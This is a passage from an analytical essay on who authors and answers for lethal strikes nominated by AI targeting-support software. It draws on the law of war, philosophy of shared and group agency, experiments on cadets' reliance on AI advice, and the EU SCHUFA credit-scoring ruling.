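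Arnon Keren, a critic of Zagzebski, points out that one can suspend judgment instead of believing or disbelieving. Zagzebski replies that an authority can also suspend judgment, and that one should then do the same. But she grants that people who mind error more than ignorance may reasonably withhold belief more often. The commander could suspend judgment on the 15 disputed objects and keep a drone over them. If another hour of footage let the commander classify them all correctly, the army would make four wrongful strikes and miss no launchers, apart from any that moved or fired in the meantime. This outcome is better than that of either full deference or the independent check if the delay does little harm.

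### Precautions and the reasonable commander

The law of war gives the commander duties that a low error rate doesn't discharge. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) applies to those who "plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimize civilian losses, and refrain from attacks that they expect to cause excessive harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its outline of the article, also lists duties to warn civilians in advance unless circumstances don't permit it, to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the law prohibits it, and to select, when there is a choice of objectives, the one that endangers civilians least. The ICRC lists these duties as customary law too, which matters because neither the United States nor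 Israel has joined the protocol.

The duty to select the least dangerous objective applies directly to the radio mast that fell below the cut-off. Those who plan an attack share this duty with the commander, so someone on the staff has to look for such alternatives, whether or not the aid does.

These rules allow some deference to machines. A commander can do "everything feasible" without personally watching all the footage, and if an aid recognizes launchers better than people do, using it may be one of the feasible precautions. Some lawyers go further and argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it, so machines might one day do it just as well. Even on that reading, someone has to make sure the whole analysis takes place. A launcher label doesn't show who lives nearby, so it can't replace a judgment about civilian harm.

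Lawyers assess that judgment by asking what a reasonable military commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. The standard allows for experience and honest disagreement, and people aren't punished for what they could learn only afterwards. But the conclusion must be one that a reasonable commander could have reached, so good faith alone isn't enough. Dorsey fears that heavy reliance on software will weaken commanders' capacity for this kind of judgment, and they will then approve strikes that an algorithm supports but the law forbids.

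The standard could also count against a commander who ignores a reliable aid. The commander needs good grounds for relying on the aid or for ignoring it. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a study for Danish defense officials, recommends giving commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the standard. A commander who knows only that the army bought the system has no basis for deciding when to trust it. If the commander also knows that it often confuses launchers with irrigation trucks, they can accept most of its labels and ask for a second look near farms.

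### A standing order to approve every score above 0.9

Deference can remain an exercise of the commander's own judgment if it meets four conditions:

1. The commander chooses it for reasons, such as good test results in similar terrain.
2. It has a limited scope, and leaves out questions that the commander has a duty to judge.
3. Someone regularly reviews whether the reasons still hold.
4. The commander, or someone acting for the commander, can revoke it, both in general and for a single strike.

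The last condition raises a problem for pre-emption. If commanders have to examine every case to find the exceptions, deferring saves them no work. Raz answers that people should look out only for clear exceptions. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, argues that a habit of obeying that good reasons can still interrupt is likely to have better results than treating directives as ruling out one's own reasons. In targeting, a commander with this habit would normally accept a label without argument but would stop if children were climbing on something labelled a launcher.

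Suppose a commander signs a standing order to approve every nomination with a score above 0.9. The score is the probability that the object is a launcher. In tests on the district's farmland, 97 percent of the labels above 0.9 were correct. If 400 nominations pass the threshold in a month, about 12 of the strikes will hit something that isn't a launcher.

The test results are a good reason to trust the labels, but they don't justify the threshold. At a score of 0.9, a strike has a 90% chance of hitting a launcher and a 10% chance of being wrongful. Striking at that score makes sense only if a wrongful strike is no more than nine times as bad as failing to strike a launcher. A commander who thinks it is 50 times as bad needs a threshold of about 0.98. If 0.9 was the default setting, the commander may have accepted the nine-to-one ratio without considering it.

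The order fails the second condition because it approves the strike as well as the label, and some of the 388 real launchers may stand beside apartment blocks. A narrower order could accept labels above 0.9 but require a person to judge the risk to civilians before each strike. The commander would then be showing ordinary deference on a question of fact. The order could also approve strikes automatically where a drone operator has just confirmed that nobody is within 500 meters. The commander would then have judged a class of strikes in advance and could explain why they were acceptable. This seems defensible for launchers in empty fields, as long as the operator actually checks the area.

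Reliance on the system needs regular review because the reasons for it can stop being true. If the fighting moves from farmland into a city, the share of wrong labels might rise from 3 to 12 percent while the screen looks the same. Analysts who recheck 50 labels a week, and who have kept the skill to recognize an error, would then find about six errors instead of one or two, and the commander could suspend the order. The staff using Lavender reportedly stopped doing such checks after two weeks.

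The commander's power to cancel the order on Friday is not enough to meet the fourth condition. If a family stops beside a launcher on Wednesday, someone has to see them and have the time and authority to call off the strike. The duty to cancel a prohibited attack supports the same requirement. If the approvals go straight to a gun crew that sees only coordinates, nobody can see the family and stop the strike.

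Even when an order meets all four conditions, the commander is the author of a policy more than of each strike. Suppose one of the 12 mistakes kills a farmer in his truck, and his relatives ask why. The commander can describe the tests, the threshold and the rockets the policy stopped, and admit expecting about a dozen such mistakes a month. The relatives may not accept this answer, but it contains the commander's own reasons. A commander who signed the order without working out the expected number of mistakes could not give this answer.

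## Decisions with several authors

A commander who signs a standing order writes the policy and leaves the individual strikes to others. More often, other people write the policy and build the software, and the commander decides on the strike. The strike may then have several authors, or its author may be the army as a whole, so it may be a mistake to look for one person who authored it.

Suppose the commander approves the strike on the command post in the apartment block, and a family upstairs dies. At least four parties had a hand in it:

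- An official wrote the strike policy, which lets commanders attack military targets inside inhabited buildings.
- Analysts labeled thousands of old images. They marked buildings with a certain kind of antenna as command posts, so the software did the same with this one.
- Engineers gave civilian harm a weight of 0.2 in the ranking, low enough for the building to reach the commander's screen.
- The commander judged that silencing the rocket crews was worth the deaths upstairs, and pressed "approve".

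If any of them had decided differently, the family might still be alive. But only the commander decided about this building. The official, the analysts and the engineers decided about buildings in general, and may never have heard of this district.

### A ship's position and a shared plan

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how US Navy crews navigate near a coast. Some sailors take bearings on landmarks, another writes them down, and another draws them as lines on a chart. The ship is where the lines cross. No sailor works out the position alone. Hutchins called this distributed cognition, meaning that a mental task is spread across people and instruments. Targeting fits the description well, since turning drone footage into a decision depends on the labels, weights, screen and commander together.

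In this sense software takes part in the decision, but so does a chart, which cannot be held responsible for a shipwreck. Distributed cognition helps explain where an error arose, but not who must answer for it. An essay in the German journal Ethik und Militär, which also treats agency as something that humans and machines produce together, describes a demonstration for a planned European air combat system. The screen labels a vehicle as a Russian air defense system with a probability of 83 percent and shows a green tick next to "RoE", for rules of engagement. Officers can click for background, but if they do so for every object, they lose most of the speed that the software offers. The essay concludes that it seems inappropriate to hold operators fully responsible for fatal errors. That may be too generous, because operators should still notice obvious errors, just as a navigator should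 notice when a plotted position is on land, even if someone else took the bearings.

Sharing an intention takes more than contributing to the same result. The philosopher Michael Bratman gives three conditions, which Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, sets out for two people, Anna and Ben:

1. Anna and Ben each intend that they do something together.
2. Each intends to do it because of both intentions, and through plans that mesh, meaning that both plans can succeed at once.
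3. All this is common knowledge between them.

A commander and a drone officer may both want to silence the rocket crews tonight. If the commander plans to strike at ten, their plans mesh if the officer plans to watch the building until then, but not if the officer plans to bring the drone home at nine. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro extends the account to hierarchies, where the subordinate intends to adopt the superior's orders as part of the plan and both know it.

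The analysts probably don't meet these conditions, because someone who labeled antennas two years ago didn't intend to join this commander in a strike. Contributing to a strike is therefore not enough to make someone its joint author in Bratman's sense.

### Whether software is a partner or a tool

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, thinks that people work with automated cars and military robots much as a parent works with a small child who is raking leaves. The parent tells the child to rake and watches to see that it is done properly, so the two are working together even if the child does most of the raking. The machines pursue goals and follow rules, but people set the goals and can stop or change the machines.

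People can work together without sharing the blame. If an adult gets a child to do most of the work in a bank robbery, the adult is responsible. By the same reasoning, commanders are responsible for what a robot does if they set its goals and would withdraw it if it performed badly. If designers also keep updating the robot to suit the commanders, it becomes harder to say which humans are most responsible. Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it, and who understands roughly how it works. For the targeting aid, these are different people. The commander can reject the targets it nominates, but it ranks them according to the engineers' preferences about civilian harm.

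Köhler accepts that people supervise such machines but denies that they collaborate with them. A car can take a passenger home without intending that the two of them get home together, so Bratman's first condition fails. People use these machines as instruments, much as the police use dogs. A trainer must train the dog well and warn of its dangers, and a handler must not use it where the foreseeable risk to bystanders is too great. Either can be responsible if the dog bites the wrong person.

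The disagreement has little effect on who is responsible, because both philosophers look for the humans behind the machine. But Köhler's view seems more accurate for a ranking program, which has no plan that could mesh with anyone's. A language model that can discuss a plan, and revise its part when the commander objects, comes closer to being a partner. It can also discuss the reasons for and against what it does, which Nyholm thought cars could not do, though this is not the same as taking responsibility for the result.

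Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, denies that such systems are agents or make decisions. Wood imagines a smart thermostat that cools an office because its owner is wearing a thick sweater, though a visiting colleague has an illness that makes cold dangerous. The owner controlled the thermostat and was the one who forgot the colleague. Wood argues that limits fixed in advance can likewise make even an unsupervised weapon "will-extending", meaning that it carries out its user's will instead of replacing it. For a targeting aid, however, it matters who fixed the limits. A ranking that gives civilian harm a weight of 0.2 extends the will of whoever chose that weight, who may not be the commander.

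### When the army itself decides

The author of a lethal decision may be the army itself. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use the term "group agent" for an organization that has its own beliefs and goals and acts on them. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List counts companies, courts and states as examples, because social scientists can't explain what these organizations do without treating them as agents. Workers don't form a group agent merely by striking together, even if they share an intention.

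A group agent can hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose a board of three officers approves a strike if a majority accepts each of three claims: the building is a military target, the expected harm is acceptable, and there is no safer alternative. Each officer rejects a different claim. Every claim then passes by two votes to one, so the board approves a strike that all three officers think is wrong. It would be odd to call any of the officers the strike's author, though the board plainly made a decision.

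List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that a group can be responsible only if it can make moral judgments and act on them, has reasonable access to the relevant information, and controls its choices. An army could meet all three conditions. List's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Holding the company itself responsible might have made up this shortfall in responsibility.

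Members can also be responsible, depending on their role. List distinguishes people who carry out the group's action, people who authorize it, and people who design the organization or system behind it. The commander, the official and the engineers fit these roles fairly well. The analysts fit less easily, and if they didn't know what their labels were for, they may have been little more than causes. The army's responsibility doesn't replace the commander's. Unlike an officer on the board, a commander with the last word can't claim to have been outvoted.

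It is an open question whether software could belong to a group agent. PhilEvents' announcement of a philosophy workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, includes the question of how software's presence would affect the group's responsibility. List thinks that sufficiently autonomous AI systems could be responsible themselves. He would allow such systems in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents or someone has agreed to take on their liability. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, Da Silva (2022) objects that the demand for moral AI is too onerous, and that liability agreements only apply norms that already hold for groups. But List says that some less autonomous systems may be best viewed as advanced tools. An aid that ranks buildings and waits for approval seems to be such a tool.

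### Too few responsible people, or too many

Holding the army responsible does not settle the responsibility of the people who wrote the policy, chose the weight and pressed the button. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

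In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that people give up too easily on assigning responsibility, and rejects several common excuses. An engineer might say that somebody else would have chosen the same weight. If that excuse worked, the other person could use it too, and nobody would be responsible. An official might say that no one could have foreseen this particular strike, but he is still responsible if he should have known that such mistakes were likely. A commander might say "I had no choice", which usually means that someone else chose the alternatives. That doesn't remove responsibility, but anyone who blames the commander must say which alternatives were realistically available.

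Software may make the problem worse. Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, a case where someone ought to be responsible for a harm but nobody is. As Nyholm summarizes the argument, the programmers can't predict what the weapon will do, the officers' orders don't fully determine it, and the weapon can't suffer punishment. The argument is weaker for a targeting aid, because a commander approves each strike. There could still be a gap if the engineers couldn't foresee an error and the commander couldn't detect it. Nyholm replies that unpredictability is no excuse in itself, because people who knowingly use a dangerous device that works at random are responsible for the harm it does.

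Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there are too many responsible people, not too few. His main example, from Bernard Williams, is a truck driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but he owes the parents an explanation, and it would be callous to tell them that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. On this view, the official, the analysts, the engineers and the commander all owe the family an answer.

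This doesn't make them all authors, because many people can be answerable for a death that only a few of them authored. The driver must answer for the child's death, but he never decided that the child should die, and the same is true of an analyst who mislabeled an antenna. A commander who knew that the family lived upstairs is in a different position. The driver may only need to say that he did his best, but the commander has to explain why the strike was worth those deaths.

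Kiener admits that this abundance creates a problem, because nobody can question hundreds of contributors, but picking out just a few would be arbitrary and unjust. One solution is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. Thompson is warier of this, because officials often "take responsibility" without suffering consequences. He would appoint independent and knowledgeable people in advance to watch for faults in the organization's structure, so that it is clear whom to blame if they neglect the job.

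### The human nearest the accident

When an automated system fails, the blame often falls on the person closest to the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system at the operator's expense.

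At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The water was actually draining out through a valve that had stuck open. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and managers had let a clogging problem continue for weeks. Two weeks after the accident, a newspaper ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error.

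A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before. Criminal and civil liability fell on the driver, not the company.

The operators did shut off the pumps, and the Uber driver had allegedly been watching a phone. So the nearest human may well deserve some blame, but not for what only designers and managers controlled. A commander is easy to blame because the approval carries the commander's name. Chiodo and colleagues point out that when a human acts only once, at the end, investigators can easily see what the human did but not how the options came about. If human and machine go back and forth many times, more of the process is visible, but it is harder to tell whose input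 made the difference. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable. It seems milder for a simple weighted sum, because an investigator can rerun it with other weights.

### Weights from headquarters and weights from a vendor

Suppose the commander and the headquarters staff agree on the weight of 0.2 on Monday, and the commander approves the strike on Wednesday. The staff adopted the commander's instructions as part of a common plan, and everyone involved knew it. The commander and the staff share an intention in Shapiro's sense, at least about how to rank targets.

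Now suppose a vendor chose 0.2 and keeps it secret. The screen, the building and the family are the same, but the commander and the vendor's engineers have no common knowledge of how their plans fit together. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots*, a reply to Nyholm, raises this kind of problem, in which several people are involved but don't obviously collaborate. The survivors would have to question different people in the two cases.

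| Question | Weight set at headquarters | Weight kept secret by a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Why may the army strike buildings where families live? | The official | The official |
| Why did the software label this one a command post? | The analysts | The analysts |
| Why did civilian harm count for so little in the ranking? | The commander and the staff | The vendor |
| Why did the army rely on this ranking? | The commander and the staff | Whoever bought it, and the commander, if aware of the secrecy |
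| Why were these deaths acceptable? | The commander | The commander |

The commander's responsibility does not shrink just because many others contributed. If responsibility were a fixed quantity, four equal contributors would bear 25 percent each, and adding six more engineers would cut the commander's share to 10 percent, even though the commander's reasons for approving the strike would be no better or worse than before. Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who holds that a person can be fully responsible without being solely responsible. Kiener allows that a smaller causal contribution may weaken someone's obligation to answer, but not that it removes the obligation.

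The two cases differ in how much of the decision the commander has to answer for. With the headquarters weight, the commander answers for both the ranking and the approval. With the vendor's weight, the commander answers for the approval, and perhaps for choosing to rely on a ranking that nobody at headquarters could explain, but not for the weight itself. Braham and van Hees call responsibility fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. They distinguish this from a responsibility void, in which none of the people involved is responsible for the outcome.

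Splitting a decision among several people can hide how little any of them decided. The commander might assume that a building full of families would not have reached the screen unless someone had already weighed the harm to them. The vendor might give that harm a low weight because it assumes the commander will do the weighing. Chiodo and colleagues warn of this two-way deferral, in which people rely too much on the machine and its designers rely too much on people. At headquarters, the commander could discover the misunderstanding by asking the staff. If the weight is secret, the commander and the vendor might never notice the misunderstanding, and nobody would have judged whether the strike was worth the families' lives.

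## When choosing becomes ratifying

When the commander and the vendor each leave it to the other to weigh the harm, the commander's approval is pure ratification. Most approvals fall between that and a decision made from scratch. A commander may check the label but not the harm, or study three nominations closely and approve the other nine with little scrutiny. Several tests could show how far an approval was a real choice, and they can give opposite results for the same commander.

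### How much the software narrowed the field

The simplest test compares how much of the selecting each side did. Information theory measures selection in bits, and each bit cuts a set of options in half. The software narrowed 3,000 objects to 12 nominations, which takes about 8 bits. The commander then approved three of the 12, which takes 2 more. By this count, the software did about 80 percent of the selecting.

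This alone proves little. Someone who searches a library of 3,000 books for "beekeeping", gets 12 results and borrows three has left the same 80 percent to the catalog, but nobody would say the catalog chose the books, because the reader picked the search term and could have tried another. The count doesn't show who set the criterion for the first 8 bits, which is what matters.

The percentage also depends on what counts as an object. If the software tracked every parked motorbike and garden shed in the district, it might start from 300,000 objects. Its share would rise to 88 percent, though the commander's work would be the same. Measuring in bits also gives every halving the same weight. Yet separating vehicles from trees is easy and uncontroversial, while dropping the radio mast and keeping the apartment block could decide who dies.

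Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, developed a more careful measure and applied it to weapons. It estimates roughly how much the outcome still depends on the human once we know what the automation did, averaged over the situations they may face. They found that the human's share is often low even when the human performs major functions, and concluded that policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading. Their model assumes that the system is stable and that its users know how well both human and machine perform.

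Douer and Meyer contrast this with an older measure, which gives a person a score of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make that person's action decisive. A commander whose approval is required is already decisive, so *N* is 0 and the score is 1, even if the commander approves without looking. Douer and Meyer's measure would give such a commander a score close to zero.

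Their measure is better at detecting rubber-stamping, but it concerns causes, and authorship also depends on reasons. It would assign a large share in the outcome to a commander who tossed a coin over each nomination, because nobody could predict the result from the software's output. It would assign almost none to a commander who studied all the footage and agreed with an excellent aid every time, even though only that commander could explain the strikes.

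### How often the commander says yes

Inspectors are more likely to look at the approval rate, since they can get it from any log. But a high rate doesn't prove that a commander is rubber-stamping. If a commander approves 99 nominations out of 100, and 99 were valid, meaning that a strike on them would be justified, a perfect judge would have approved 99 too.

Suppose two commanders each review 100 nominations, of which 90 are valid and 10 are not. One approves all the valid nominations and two of the invalid ones. The other approves 95 percent of both kinds, or on average 85.5 valid and 9.5 invalid nominations.

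| | Valid ones approved | Invalid ones approved | Approval rate | Difference between valid and invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First commander | 100% | 20% | 92% | 80 points |
| Second commander | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 points |

The approval rates are only three points apart, but the second commander's answers don't depend on whether a target is valid. This commander could look more independent to an inspector, without judging any better, by rejecting 30 percent of nominations at random. The approval rate would fall to 70 percent, but the commander would still approve seven invalid targets and would reject 27 valid ones.

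*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), which discusses human supervision in general, similarly recommends checking how often supervisors reject the machine's output, why they do so and how long they take, but warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight. In 1988, for example, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. In this case, ratifying the machine's answer would have been better than rejecting it.

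Auditing approvals is more useful than counting them, although the strikes may already have happened by the time of the audit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that case-by-case approval turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, and suggests checking a sample of the cases where the human agreed with the machine. If analysts rechecked 50 of each commander's approvals, they would expect to find about one invalid target for the first commander and five for the second.

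### Whether the merits or the framing moved the decision

A better test is whether the commander would decide differently if the merits of the strike changed, but would make the same decision if only the framing changed.

The table already contains a version of the first part. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes taking advice from a machine as a signal detection task, in which people try to tell correct advice from incorrect. The hit rate is how often they follow correct advice, and the false-alarm rate is how often they follow incorrect advice. The first commander's rates are 100 and 20 percent, while the second's are both 95 percent. Using both rates also separates two faults that a single approval rate mixes: using too little of the machine's advice, and being unable to tell when it is wrong.

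On these figures, only the first commander is judging, provided that commander personally told the valid nominations from the invalid ones. If the scores are good, a third commander who never opens the footage and approves everything scored above 0.8 could also approve all 90 valid nominations and two invalid ones. The third commander's row in the table would be identical to the first's, even though the software had sorted the nominations.

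To tell the commanders apart, an army would have to change the merits of a strike without changing its score. In an exercise, it could take a nomination that scores 0.91 and add children to the footage. The first commander would refuse the strike and the third would approve it.

In the second part of the test, the army shows the same nominations to similar officers, or to the same officers some weeks apart, with red labels one time and yellow the other. Suppose the first commander approves two of the ten invalid nominations when the labels are yellow, but five when they are red. The difference between the approval rates for valid and invalid nominations then drops from 80 percentage points to 50. This commander is still judging, but the color now influences the decisions. The test is fair only if the framing carries no real information.

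Of the tests so far, this one comes closest to capturing authorship because it directly measures how responsive the commander is to reasons, but it still has several weaknesses.

Someone has to know which nominations are invalid. That is feasible for labels, but people may disagree about whether the civilian harm would be excessive. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes the same difficulty in European law. A hiring software vendor may count its results as fair if the software selects minority applicants at 80 percent or more of the rate of the most successful group. The employer who uses the software, or a court, may apply a stricter standard. They will then disagree about which recommendations were mistakes, and so about whether the person who followed them was biased towards the machine. The article concludes that, for now, expert testimony seems to be the only workable way to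 prove such bias.

The test is harder to run when the software makes few errors. If one nomination in a hundred is invalid, a commander who reviews 12 a day sees an invalid one about every eight days, so an army would have to plant errors in exercises to learn anything soon.

A poor result doesn't always reflect badly on the commander either. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives reasons people miss signs of a machine's mistake, including badly designed screens and too little time, as well as lapses in attention, motivation and training. If the children are four pixels high, the commander's failure to react shows that the decision wasn't responsive, but it doesn't show that the commander didn't care. A good result also doesn't show that the list was complete.

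### Three experiments on soldiers and cadets

Researchers have recently run experiments that resemble parts of this test, and none of them found the obedience that critics of targeting aids expect.

The largest study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more reluctant to strike on the software's recommendation than on a human analyst's, especially when the strike would cause high collateral damage. In the second experiment, participants also saw more of the information behind the recommendation (three points of source data, according to a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026)). Shereshevsky reports that the extra detail removed the gap between machine and human analysts, but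 stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

An officer who refuses a strike because software proposed it, but would approve the same strike on an analyst's word, is reacting to the source rather than judging the target. That can be sensible if the officer has reason to think the analyst more reliable. Otherwise it is a framing effect, though one that favors restraint. The second experiment is more encouraging, since the source mattered less once people had something to examine. But extra detail improves decisions only if it makes people more willing to approve valid strikes and no more willing to approve invalid ones.

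According to the same reader's comment, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, a commander can decide independently of the software and still be influenced by something other than the merits of a strike.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 military cadets in Australia on decisions to shoot. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, playing a gunner who protects a patrol from 500 meters away. In one set of clips, a stranger came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a stranger walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips carried labels like those of image recognition software, which could be right or wrong. The cadets could shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

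The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes, and that warning them the labels could be inaccurate may have contributed to the result. The study is small, and its margins of error leave room for a moderate effect.

In the cabin clips, the cadets' accuracy depended heavily on what the stranger was carrying. Read as an ordinary logistic model, the published estimates for the sharper footage imply that cadets decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when it was a camera. Many cadets apparently shot people who posed no threat, and correct labels didn't measurably help. The cadets were authors of their decisions in the sense that the software didn't make them, but that independence didn't protect the person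 with the camera.

Kahn and colleagues ran the third experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared 236 cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, some of it wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

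In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and members of the public in 9.0 percent. These figures understate the danger, because the advice was wrong in only about half of the trials. For wrong advice alone, and after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets would follow it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of trials against 4.6 percent), but whether the adviser was a machine or a human made little difference to them. This is close to what one would want, since testing is a reason to trust advice.

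Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure is harder to interpret because it seems to include cadets who had given the right answer before they saw the advice, and so had no need to switch. Five easy rounds per cadet, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, should give about 524 trials, close to the 516 that the comparison covers. About 258 of those 516 would have had correct advice, and cadets supposedly rejected it in 229, which is hard to believe of people who got 77 percent of the practice rounds right.

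The study has other limits. It compares a survey from 2022 with one from 2025, so it can't show whether training caused the difference. It tested whether people follow wrong advice, but not whether they overlook something the machine fails to flag, which is how a commander would miss the mast. The students were also identifying aircraft in a survey, where a mistake couldn't kill anyone.

### Cautious cadets and 20-second reviews

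These results seem to contradict the reports that Israeli reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked. Kahn and colleagues think it likely that early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. But even if the reports are accurate, the results could be consistent with them, because the experiments and the war differ in what people could see, what they had heard about the software, and what their superiors wanted.

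The Australian cadets could see the stranger's hands, but a reviewer with a name, a score and 20 seconds has little evidence for checking the machine's answer. The cadets had also heard that the labels might be wrong, whereas the Israeli reviewers were reportedly working from a list that had passed a spot check.

Pressure from superiors may matter most. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish inherent shortages of time from induced ones. The shortage in nuclear early warning is inherent, because a missile usually arrives within 30 minutes of launch. In Gaza, they argue, it was induced. The reported output of one targeting division rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and a source said that superiors judged its members by how many targets they produced. Officers also had an incentive to follow the software,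 because an officer who wrongly overrules it takes the blame personally, while one who follows it can blame the software.

Such a shortage can arise without any emergency. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 entries take about 206 hours to review, so 20 reviewers working ten hours a day could finish in just over one day. At ten minutes each, the same team would need about a month. If the army wants the list reviewed by tomorrow, the team can spend only about 20 seconds on each entry, whatever the reviewers think of the software.

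So people can ratify a machine's choices without being biased towards machines. Kahn and colleagues argue that if the rules require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the rules. A reviewer might deeply distrust Lavender and still approve every man on the list because that was the job. The three experiments mostly measured what individuals do when they are free to judge, not how many people in a war have that freedom.

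Review time can show that a commander did not examine a case, but it cannot confirm that they did. Twenty seconds is too short to examine an unfamiliar case, though it may be enough for a commander who has watched a compound for three weeks to confirm that today's picture matches what they have seen. Another commander could spend an hour on a file while thinking about something else.

### When a credit score counts as the decision

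In a case about loans, a European court had to decide when a human's approval stops counting as the decision. SCHUFA, a German company, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A woman who couldn't get a loan asked how SCHUFA had scored her. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 percent and explained its method in general terms. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and added that the banks made the actual decisions.

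European data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that seriously affect them and rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, argued in effect that it only advised and that someone else decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this defense in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court held that where a bank "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself a decision.

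The Court also worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the customer no explanation of its scoring, and the bank couldn't give one because it generally doesn't know how the score was calculated. The commander who doesn't know the vendor's secret weight is in the same position as the bank. This part of the ruling is close to the idea of answerability, since the Court was looking for the party that knows the reasons.

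The ruling governs personal data, but its test can be tried on a target list. The commander who approved three nominations out of twelve did not draw strongly on the software in choosing what to strike, since only a quarter of the nominations led to a strike. But the software's exclusion of the other 2,988 objects was final. By the Court's standard, then, the commander chose the targets, but the exclusions were the software's decision. That seems fairer than saying either made the whole decision.

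The test works less well for the two commanders with 100 nominations. They agree with the aid 92 and 95 percent of the time, which is "in almost all cases" for both, although the first would have approved the valid targets from the footage alone. "Draws strongly" is the better phrase because it concerns why the person agreed as well as how often. Courts will often have to infer the reason for agreement from how often the person agreed. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in this customer's case.

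Under the Court's ruling, as Nathan Genicot points out in the Verfassungsblog article, the same score can be a decision when one bank uses it and only advice when another does, and SCHUFA can't know in advance which it will be. That is inconvenient for a company trying to follow the law, but it seems right about authorship. Identical software could leave the decision to the commander at one headquarters and in effect replace the commander's decision at another. The Court also did not hold that the bank had decided nothing. Counting the score as a decision makes another party answerable for the result without excusing the person who approved it.

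### What a commander must be in a position to do

The tests so far examine what people did. Amoroso and colleagues instead ask what they were able to do. They start from the Red Cross's position on autonomous weapons, which holds that people must be able to judge whether a weapon will attack only lawful military targets, and to step in if necessary. Their extended standard applies the same thinking to targeting aids. It requires that the human decision-makers be in a position to:

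- assess whether what the software claims to have detected is really there
- form considered and well-informed judgments about its recommendations
- evaluate the likely effects of acting on them
- filter its information and advice

The human is supposed to be a fail-safe who catches errors that the software can't. Amoroso and colleagues argue that even when a person approves every strike, time pressure, too much information and incentives from superiors can leave only a façade of control. They also doubt that faster software gives people more time. For example, a missile warning that arrives two minutes earlier doesn't help if someone needs three minutes to check it.

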